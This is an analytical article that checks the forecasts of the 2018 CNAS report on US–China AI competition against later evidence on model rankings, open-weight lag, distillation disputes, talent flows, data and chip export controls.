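# The 2018 CNAS report "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence": its forecasts checked against later events

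## What the report said in 2018 and which claims can be scored

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect economic and military competition between states, especially the United States and China. Michael Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre wrote it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 25 July 2018.

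Governments had only recently begun to treat AI as a matter of national power. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" describes that match as a "Sputnik moment" of sorts for China. The Chinese government released a national AI plan in July 2017, and two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States had no comparable national strategy.

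The report was the last of three that CNAS published in summer 2018. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Scharre and Horowitz, appeared on 19 June and explains machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, and "narrow" AI, meaning systems skilled in only one domain. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* followed on 10 July and surveys possible uses of AI in defence, intelligence and diplomacy, as well as possible effects on jobs and domestic politics. The third report is about which countries stood to gain from AI.

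Horowitz (2018) had already made much of the argument at greater length that May in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He considered only narrow AI because he thought narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and because experts disagreed about whether more general systems were close or hundreds of years away. The CNAS report rests on the same assumption.

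Two of the report's four authors later worked at the Pentagon on subjects they had written about. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, served at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and rose to deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to his Perry World House biography, *Michael C. Horowitz*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* credits him with a major role in revising Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions. Allen joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, and CSIS (2022), the think tank that hired him afterwards, credits him with overseeing the development and implementation of the department's AI strategy. At CSIS he wrote an influential report on cutting off China's access to advanced chips, and he now runs his own research firm, according to SEMICON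 Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*. Scharre had worked in government earlier, leading the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, and is now CNAS's executive vice president, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre*. Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, has stayed in research. CNAS's *Elsa B. Kania* lists a Harvard doctorate and a 2026 fellowship at West Point's Modern War Institute.

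These careers make the 2018 report harder to score. It urged the government to adopt AI tools quickly, restrict exports of sensitive technology and lead on norms for military AI. Where American policy later moved in those directions, someone who had recommended the change may have helped bring it about.

### The argument

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, "more akin to electricity or the combustion engine" than to a nuclear device or a battleship, because it changes many activities instead of doing one job. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, uses a stricter definition from economics, which has three criteria. First, the technology has great potential for continual improvement. Second, many industries use it, and they use it for different things.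 A screw fails this test because it only fastens things together, even though it is used throughout the economy. Third, most of the benefit arrives when other technologies change to suit it. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the main productivity gains came after they gave each machine its own motor.

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" uses the electricity analogy more loosely. Electricity gave armed forces some revolutionary tools, such as radio and radar, and some minor improvements, such as electric detonators in place of burning fuses. The report predicts that AI will bring a similar mixture.

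"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" then examines how earlier technological upheavals changed the balance of power. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution, and other countries needed decades to catch up. In the Second, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, several powers competed in chemicals, oil and automobiles, and none dominated. The Third, which began with microprocessors in the late 1970s, helped the United States pull further ahead. The report attributes these different outcomes to two conditions.

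A first-mover advantage is a lasting lead gained by being first, and it exists only if others cannot easily copy the invention. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to those who copy, buy or adopt it, and the faster it happens, the less of its lead the first mover keeps. France invented exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and to better effect. Stealth aircraft technology, by contrast, had only military uses and was very hard for rivals to reproduce, and the United States held its lead for a generation.

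The other condition is how well organisations adopt the invention, and the main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first one, HMS *Furious*, but the Royal Navy led the world in battleships and saw the carrier as a source of spotter planes for them. The United States and Japan, then rising naval powers, recognised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield with striking power of its own. Within a generation they had ended the battleship's dominance of naval warfare.

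Horowitz derives both conditions from adoption capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it requires. Commercial demand speeds diffusion because it gives firms in many countries their own reasons to develop the technology. Adoption slows when the innovation threatens the people who run the organisation. Horowitz gives the example of the US Air Force, which is led mostly by fighter pilots and has been hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

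The CNAS report next offers six candidates for what will make a country powerful in AI, with the caution that "it is hard to know at this point":

- **Data:** large quantities of the right type for the task in hand.
- **Talent:** people able to build AI systems, whether a country trains them or attracts them from abroad.
- **Computing resources ("compute"):** the hardware needed to train AI systems.
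- **Organisations able to adopt AI:** companies and agencies with the people, strategy and training to use it.
- **Public-private cooperation:** the government's ability to draw on innovation in private companies.
- **Willingness to act:** readiness to permit uses that other countries restrict for the sake of privacy or other values.

The report does not rank or weight the six elements, so readers cannot use the list to tell whether a country that leads on three and trails on the other three is ahead overall.

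Compute has the most bearing on how easily AI can be copied. Training an advanced system takes large amounts of computing power and, increasingly, specialised chips, so in that respect AI is like hardware, which is expensive and slow to spread. Once trained, a system is software and may need orders of magnitude less computing power to run. In 2018 researchers were already publishing their methods and giving trained models away online. The authors concluded that AI could be hard to create but easy to pass on, depending on who made it and whether they were willing to share or export it.

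The report predicted that military uses of AI would spread at different speeds. Image recognition has obvious commercial value, so companies around the world would develop it and military versions would spread quickly. Battle management software, which helps commanders coordinate a whole operation, has no close civilian counterpart, so a country that mastered it might keep its lead for longer.

Horowitz turns this contrast into two scenarios. In one, military AI grows out of commercial products, spreads quickly and narrows the gap between the United States, China and others. In the other, it depends on military research, and competition stays concentrated among the leading military powers. He does not choose between them, and calls forecasts in this field "necessarily tentative". That caution was reasonable given what was known in 2018, but it means most later outcomes fit one scenario or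 the other.

Ding and Dafoe accept the analogy with electricity but reject the first scenario. In their view "technological laggards do not inevitably catch up", because a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread through an armed force and favors countries with a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, yet its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces could not take full advantage of electrification. This objection applies less to the second scenario, in which existing powers keep their lead. The analogy alone does little to settle who gains, since two careful readings of the history of electricity lead to opposite expectations.

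"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" is more definite about the shape of the competition. Only two countries could run the race to the moon, but the report expects the contest over AI to be "much more multipolar and multisector". It puts the United States and China in the lead and notes that Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Russia are also investing. It argues that rich states with small populations might gain the most relative to their size, because AI lets a country substitute capital for labour. It then presents three case studies, on China, India and Russia.

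Two terms from the Chinese case recur in the later record. Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of linking civilian technology and industry to military needs. Intelligentization is what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls the stage of modernisation built on AI, which is to follow one built on information technology.

### Four kinds of claim

The report mixes statements of quite different standing, often within one paragraph.

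Some of the report's claims are judgments about the world in 2018. The report says, for example, that China has "a significant edge in public-private integration" over the United States. That claim could have been wrong when it was published, and later events help to check it only to the extent that they show what was already true in 2018.

Other statements are the authors' own claims about the future, and only these are forecasts in the strict sense. The clearest is "China likely will remain at the forefront of advances in AI."

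A third group consists of targets and projections that the report repeats from governments and consultants, such as China's aim of an AI industry worth "1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion) by 2030". Nearly all of the report's dates and figures about the future are in this group. If China reaches its target, the foresight should be credited to Chinese government planners rather than to the report.

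The report ends with recommendations under eleven headings, the first being that "the United States needs a national AI strategy". Recommendations are not predictions, so their later adoption is not evidence of foresight. It shows that the authors had influence or that other people agreed with them.

The report's forecasts are few and loosely worded. It gives no probabilities and almost no dates, although the official U.S. Department of War biography of Michael C. Horowitz, who co-wrote it, lists geopolitical forecasting methodology among his fields of expertise. The second report in the same CNAS series made a more exact forecast. It said forged audio and video were "likely less than five years away" from fooling an untrained ear and eye, which could be checked in July 2023. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence", the third report in the series, contains no comparable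 forecast.

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" hedges many of its claims with "could" or "may". For example, India "could" emerge as a major player, and Russian work on military AI "could" have a real impact on the battlefield. Such claims are unfalsifiable because they remain true whether or not the event happens. They deserve no credit as predictions, though they may have been useful to a policymaker in 2018 as a list of things to watch.

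### The rule for the verdicts

The forecasts have no dates, so the cut-off for all of them is December 2026, a little more than eight years after publication. A claim is *borne out* if the record up to then agrees with its main parts, *partly borne out* if one substantial part holds and another fails, and *wrong* if the record contradicts it. It is *too vague to score* if no realistic outcome would have counted against it. A target with a later date stays open until that date, though progress towards it is worth recording.

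A hedged forecast can still be scored if it contains a measurable comparison, such as the suggestion that Israel and Singapore may gain more than other countries. The verdict then applies to the comparison. Forecasts of continuity get less credit than forecasts of change. The United States and China were already ahead in 2018, so predicting that they would stay ahead did not take much insight.

Recommendations receive no verdict and are absent from the table.

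| Claim in the 2018 report | Kind | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| China has a "significant edge" over the United States in public-private integration | Judgment about 2018 | How readily each country's technology firms worked with its armed forces at the time |
| China "likely will remain at the forefront" of AI | Forecast | Performance of the best Chinese models against the best American ones |
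| Competition in AI will be "much more multipolar" than the space race | Forecast | The number of countries that build leading systems, and their shares of compute |
| Rich states with small populations, such as Israel and Singapore, may gain the largest relative edge | Hedged forecast | Their economic and military gains from AI compared with those of larger states |
| Countries that acquire and apply large, relevant datasets will gain national power | Forecast | Whether the holders of the most data produce the strongest systems |
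| Countries that recruit and train top AI talent will have an edge | Forecast | Where leading researchers train and work, set against where leading systems come from |
| Organisations with more compute will have an advantage in building cutting-edge systems | Forecast | The compute behind the leading models and who owns it |
| Trained systems could spread more easily than the capacity to create them | Hedged forecast | The quality of models that anyone can download, and how far they trail the best |
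| Military uses that resemble commercial ones will spread faster than battle management | Forecast | Which armed forces have acquired each, and how soon after the first |
| China is to have an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Reported target | Official and independent figures for the industry's size |
| The PLA aspires to use AI to leapfrog the United States | Reported aim | Chinese procurement and outside assessments of the PLA's capabilities |

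## National plans and model measurements: China's rise and the American response

In 2017, a year before CNAS forecast that China would stay at the forefront of AI, the Chinese government set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its national plan, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which the CNAS co-author Elsa Kania worked on, the "core" AI industry should be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries are 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. China should also be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal that is harder to measure.

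### Official totals and private money

By the official count, China passed the plan's 2030 target five years early. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said the core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the plan's target for 2025.

This total is weak evidence because the government that set the target also does the counting. Xinhua's account has no definition of "core", and a ministry can raise the total by classifying more companies, such as robot makers, as AI companies. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to annual sales. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), another official from the same ministry gave the same figure in December 2026, although the number of AI companies had risen from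 6,200 to 6,600.

Company revenue provides a rough check on the official total. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those six firms accounted for the whole official total, the two American companies would have to earn about $1.7 trillion a year, far more than they do. Most of the total must therefore come from other kinds of company. The target date is 2030, so it is too early to tell whether China will meet the target.

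American AI companies received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese ones received, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey. These figures cover private financing such as venture capital, so they exclude what an established company like Alibaba spends from its own revenue. They also exclude China's guidance funds, which are state investment funds that seek profits while serving official priorities.

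Those funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of just under $8 billion a year. If that average were added to China's 2025 figure, the US figure would still be about 14 times as large. The funds probably spent more in recent years, but they would have to spend more than thirty times the average to close the gap. However, investment is only an input, and the forecast was about AI itself.

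### Comparing the models

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list does not cover every model. A model whose authors work in two countries can also count for both. China appears to produce many noteworthy models, but the counts do not measure how good its best one is.

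Stanford HAI measures model quality with Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores that resemble Elo ratings in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI reports this 39-point difference as 2.7% and concludes that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed".

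The percentage says little, because only the difference between two Elo scores has a meaning and the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would compare exactly as before, yet the gap would fall to 1.6%. It is more useful to convert the points into the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 39 points gives:

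1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Leaving ties aside, the American model would win about 56% of comparisons. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best freely downloadable model by 174 points, which by the same formula meant winning about 73%.

A 56% win rate is a narrow lead, but it may understate the difference in ability because voters cannot tell two models apart on questions that both answer well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some developers rank higher partly because they adapted their models to Arena.

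### The lag in months

Another approach is to estimate how long ago the leading models were as good as China's best are now. Most such estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a general performance index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, and a publicly available closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published with Epoch AI in October.

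The two studies differ partly because they tested different models. Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until 4 November, so the leading open-weight model in Lee and Barry's study was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The measured lag also depends on what is tested. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter average lag on Epoch AI's general index than Lee and Barry found on cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

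*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lag by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

The lag also grows by a day for every day without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from that date gives an initial lag of 52 days, which is the fairer figure for comparing countries. However, Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

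By all these estimates, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones, so the forecast that China would remain at the forefront counts as *borne out*. It deserves somewhat more credit than most forecasts that things will stay the same, because the United States had a substantial lead on Arena in 2023 and China took until early 2025 to close most of it. China has not yet become the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

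### Two leading countries

CNAS also expected competition in AI to be "much more multipolar" than the space race. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, had predicted a "duopoly" of the United States and China. The report cites his forecast but argues that "a range of contenders" would also have opportunities.

Lee was closer to being right. Apart from the United States, China and South Korea, no country in Stanford HAI's chart had more than one notable model in 2025, and Epoch AI describes the United States and China as "far ahead of everyone else". France's Mistral is a serious developer, but in March 2026 its best model was 87 points behind Anthropic's on Arena, so it would be expected to lose about 62% of comparisons between the two.

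The countries that the CNAS report singled out have done less at the frontier:

- India attracted $4.1 billion in private AI investment in 2025, a third of China's total, but does not appear in the chart of notable models.
- Israel attracted $3.6 billion, or roughly $350 per resident, while the American figure was more than $800.
- Singapore attracted $1.8 billion, roughly $300 per resident, though 61% of its population uses generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States.

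The forecast of multipolarity was wrong about who would build the leading systems. Many countries use AI and invest in it, but that was also true of other technologies that two countries dominated.

### The "national team"

The report forecast that China's largest technology companies would "remain integral players". The government had named several of them to a "national team" and given each a field: autonomous vehicles for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba's cloud business, medical imaging for Tencent and voice technology for iFlytek.

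Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than any other Chinese organisation, by Stanford HAI's count. Baidu released one, and neither Tencent nor iFlytek appears on HAI's chart. Four start-ups founded after July 2018 (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax) released 12 between them.

Counting notable models is a harsh way to judge Baidu, whose assignment was driverless cars. Its Apollo Go service completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up 175% in a year. The expectation is *partly borne out*. Alibaba and Baidu still matter, but the companies that did most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI were outside the team.

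### Open weights and distillation

The 2018 report suggested that trained systems could spread more easily than the ability to create them, and Chinese companies have provided the clearest support for this. In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) writes that at least seven Chinese developers produce highly capable models with open weights. War on the Rocks (2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models.

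Downloading a model is easier than running it. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most individuals could not run it, but many companies and governments could, though few of them could have trained it. Smaller models spread more widely, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

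The caveat about makers' willingness to export may soon matter in China. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Wire China (2026). The strictest option discussed was a ban on public release.

Capabilities can spread even when a developer keeps its weights secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American companies prohibit competitors from using it on their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission on a large scale, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)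 reports that in April a White House memo accused actors, mostly based in China, of using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

The accusers have a commercial or political interest in the matter, but Toner (2026), a researcher on Chinese AI and former OpenAI board member, also told the Senate that there was "strong evidence" of the practice. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its success. According to the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences.

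Neither point settles the dispute, because a company can invent a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers, including answers it collected before the defences improved. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign adds to a model. If distillation adds a lot, China's position at the forefront depends partly on being able to keep copying American models.

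The answer matters less for the forecast about diffusion, because open weights alone are enough to count it as *borne out*. Any successful distillation would be further evidence for it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

The authors warned that America's "Sputnik moment" might come too late, "when China already has a decisive edge". (They misremembered the original. Their report has the Soviet Union launching a person into space in 1958, but Sputnik was an uncrewed satellite, launched in October 1957.)

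The nearest equivalent to Sputnik so far came in January 2025. On the 20th, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about one-thirtieth of the price, according to Epoch AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors feared that cheaper training methods would hurt existing businesses, and major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Stanford HAI.

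China did not have a decisive edge at the time. In February 2025, R1 was five points behind o1 on Arena, which means voters preferred each model about equally often. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it was released. The alarm therefore came early enough for the United States to respond. Kimi K3 caused similar anxiety in Silicon Valley again in July 2026.

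The report described a late awakening only as "one risk", so the claim is *too vague to score*. The danger it described has not materialised.

### American strategy, the commission and measurement

The report recommended a national AI strategy. It also praised members of Congress for drafting legislation on an AI commission and described a bill by Representative Elise Stefanik to create one, but it did not itself recommend a commission.

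Congress created the commission too soon after the report for the report to have been the cause. The House passed the final text of the annual defence authorisation act on 26 July 2018, the day after CNAS published the report, and President Trump signed it on 13 August. The act established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It also reformed foreign investment screening and export control law, both of which were on the CNAS list.

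Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The CNAS report mentions that both men had compared the AI race to the race to the moon. The commission's final report, in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

A national strategy took longer and changed with each president. In February 2019 Trump ordered agencies to give priority to AI research but provided no new money. Congress added a coordinating office in the White House in January 2021. President Biden's order of October 2023 put more emphasis on safety testing, and Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. In July 2025 his administration published its own strategy, America's AI Action Plan, which calls for fewer regulatory barriers, more data centres and exports of American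 AI to allies. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before share prices fell over R1, so the fall did not prompt it.

It is hard to credit any of these strategies with keeping the United States ahead, because American companies held their lead as the strategies changed and relied mostly on private money. Stanford HAI estimates that the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors spent 14 times as much in 2025 alone.

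The report also urged the government to measure AI progress abroad and track how it spreads. For years universities, companies and non-profit groups did most of the public measurement. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed American ones in performance and security. A year later CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

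These evaluations cover individual models after their release, whereas the 2018 report proposed a "comprehensive program" covering many countries. CNAS has also changed its view of what to measure. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises Remler's argument that policymakers should look at the absolute risks of Chinese systems rather than who is ahead. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) was still calling for a better evidence base on Chinese models, eight years after it first recommended one.

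## Counts of data, researchers and chips: the inputs to AI power

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far less private investment. Data, talent and compute, the first three of the 2018 report's six elements, may partly explain this. Researchers have tried to count all three.

### Data

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" called data "the fuel" of narrow AI. It said American companies such as Google were ahead of newcomers because they already held so much data. It also said that state control of the internet let China harvest data "in a much more systematic way" than the United States.

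This was a reasonable view of AI as it was in 2018. Most commercial systems then learned from labelled examples. A facial recognition program needed many photographs, each labelled with a person's identity, and a government with street cameras and identity records had plenty. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested the idea on Chinese facial recognition companies in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). Companies whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance data later released more commercial software than those with less access.

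Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text itself contains the right answer and nobody has to label it. They can learn from almost any writing, and much of it is public. In 2020 OpenAI took 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that Chinese companies can also download. State control of the internet does little to help China gather this kind of data, because censorship only removes text from the Chinese web.

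Later training methods fit the report's account of data even less well. Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so they can generate training material themselves. If the American accusations of distillation are right, Chinese companies also went to considerable trouble to collect American models' answers, which suggests that their domestic data did not meet their needs.

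Scharre returned to the subject in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about data, compute, talent and institutions. He doubted that China had an advantage in data, arguing that a company's access to data depends on how many users it has rather than on its home country's population, and that American platforms have users all over the world. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, likewise describe Google and Meta as having far larger and more diverse user bases than their Chinese competitors.

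Private data still matters where the public web has little relevant data. A driverless car company needs recordings of driving, and a hospital system needs patient records. The 2018 report similarly warned that mobile phone data is useless for training a system to read satellite images. Its forecast that countries with large, relevant datasets would gain power is *partly borne out*. The leading systems need enormous amounts of data, but exclusive national datasets have not determined who builds them.

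### Researchers

The report predicted that countries that recruit and train top talent would have an edge, and suggested that human capital might determine which country led. The most widely used figures on AI talent come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

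In the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. In 2022 the American share was 42% and the Chinese share 28%. Researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29% of the sample to nearly half. The conference grew over those three years, so the number of researchers working in the United States may not have fallen. Both samples also leave out people who do not publish, and leading AI companies now keep much of their best work private.

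Sheehan and Zhuang, at the Carnegie Endowment, used the 2019 sample to check whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States. Of the 100 people in it who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution, 87 were still at American institutions by late 2025, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese people who came to the United States for doctorates have stayed, and 87% is not clearly different in a group of only 100.

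Only ten went to China, but they included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A Hoover Institution study from June 2026 covers the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Career histories could be found for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were in this group. This is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers by itself.

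The study is poor evidence about how many Chinese researchers return from abroad. It found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but everyone in the sample had worked on papers for a Chinese company, so people who stayed in America and joined Google could not appear in it. The careers of the other 85 authors are unknown, and could raise or lower the 53.5% figure considerably.

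According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, net inflow of AI talent to the United States fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025 but remained positive. The data do not cover talent in China, so they cannot show whether more people stayed in China instead of moving to the United States.

A country can keep most of its existing researchers even as fewer new ones arrive. Carnegie's group shrank by 13% in six years, or about 2.3% a year. At that rate, and with no replacements, it would take about twelve years to lose a quarter of its members. A country can therefore stop attracting researchers long before it runs short of them. Carnegie's sample includes only people who had arrived by 2019, so it cannot show changes among those who came later or never came.

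The report recommended immigration policies that would encourage the best AI researchers to come to the United States and stay. Policy has mostly done the opposite. Sheehan and Zhuang describe restrictions on student visas from 2018, long delays in renewals and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. The main visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for people who were abroad. The United States was already becoming less successful at attracting new arrivals.

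China has also been recruiting. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which young science and technology graduates can apply for without an employer's invitation. Good jobs at home are probably a stronger attraction for Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China now offers many opportunities to work at the forefront of AI, but offered few five or ten years earlier.

The forecast about talent is *borne out*, since the two countries with the most top researchers also build the best models. China gained ground mainly by training and retaining researchers, and less by attracting foreigners.

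The report was less accurate on education. It predicted that the shift from the humanities to science, technology, engineering and mathematics would accelerate, and described an opportunity for trade schools to teach coding. Computing was one of the fastest-growing subjects in American universities for several years afterwards. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science then fell by more than 12% in a single year, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard in October 2026. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over two years. Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

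Computing is only one technical subject, so the expectation about technical study is *partly borne out*. The suggestion about trade schools, that there "may be an opportunity", is *too vague to score*. It has turned out to be poor advice for school leavers, because the authors did not consider that AI might learn to write code.

### Chip controls

The report explained at some length why advanced AI needs specialised chips, but its advice on exports was a single clause about "restricting the export of sensitive technologies", which did not mention chips. Within a few years, export controls on chips were the main American policy for slowing Chinese AI.

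In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of Nvidia's A100 and other advanced chips to China. In *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS report published that month, Allen identified four things the rules were meant to deny China: AI chips, the software to design them, the machines to make them, and the components of those machines. The 2018 report considered how much computing power a country might have, but did not discuss how one country could withhold it from another.

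Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which just met the rules. They did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* In October 2023, BIS restricted these chips too. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

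US policy on chip exports changed direction repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and agreed in July to let H20 sales resume. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

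In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy on such licences from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

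Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The controls applied to a chip's buyer, so a data centre in Malaysia could own the chip and let a Chinese company use it over the internet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers noted in May that this was legal, citing Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

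BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. They also need one for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American companies' data centres in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement.

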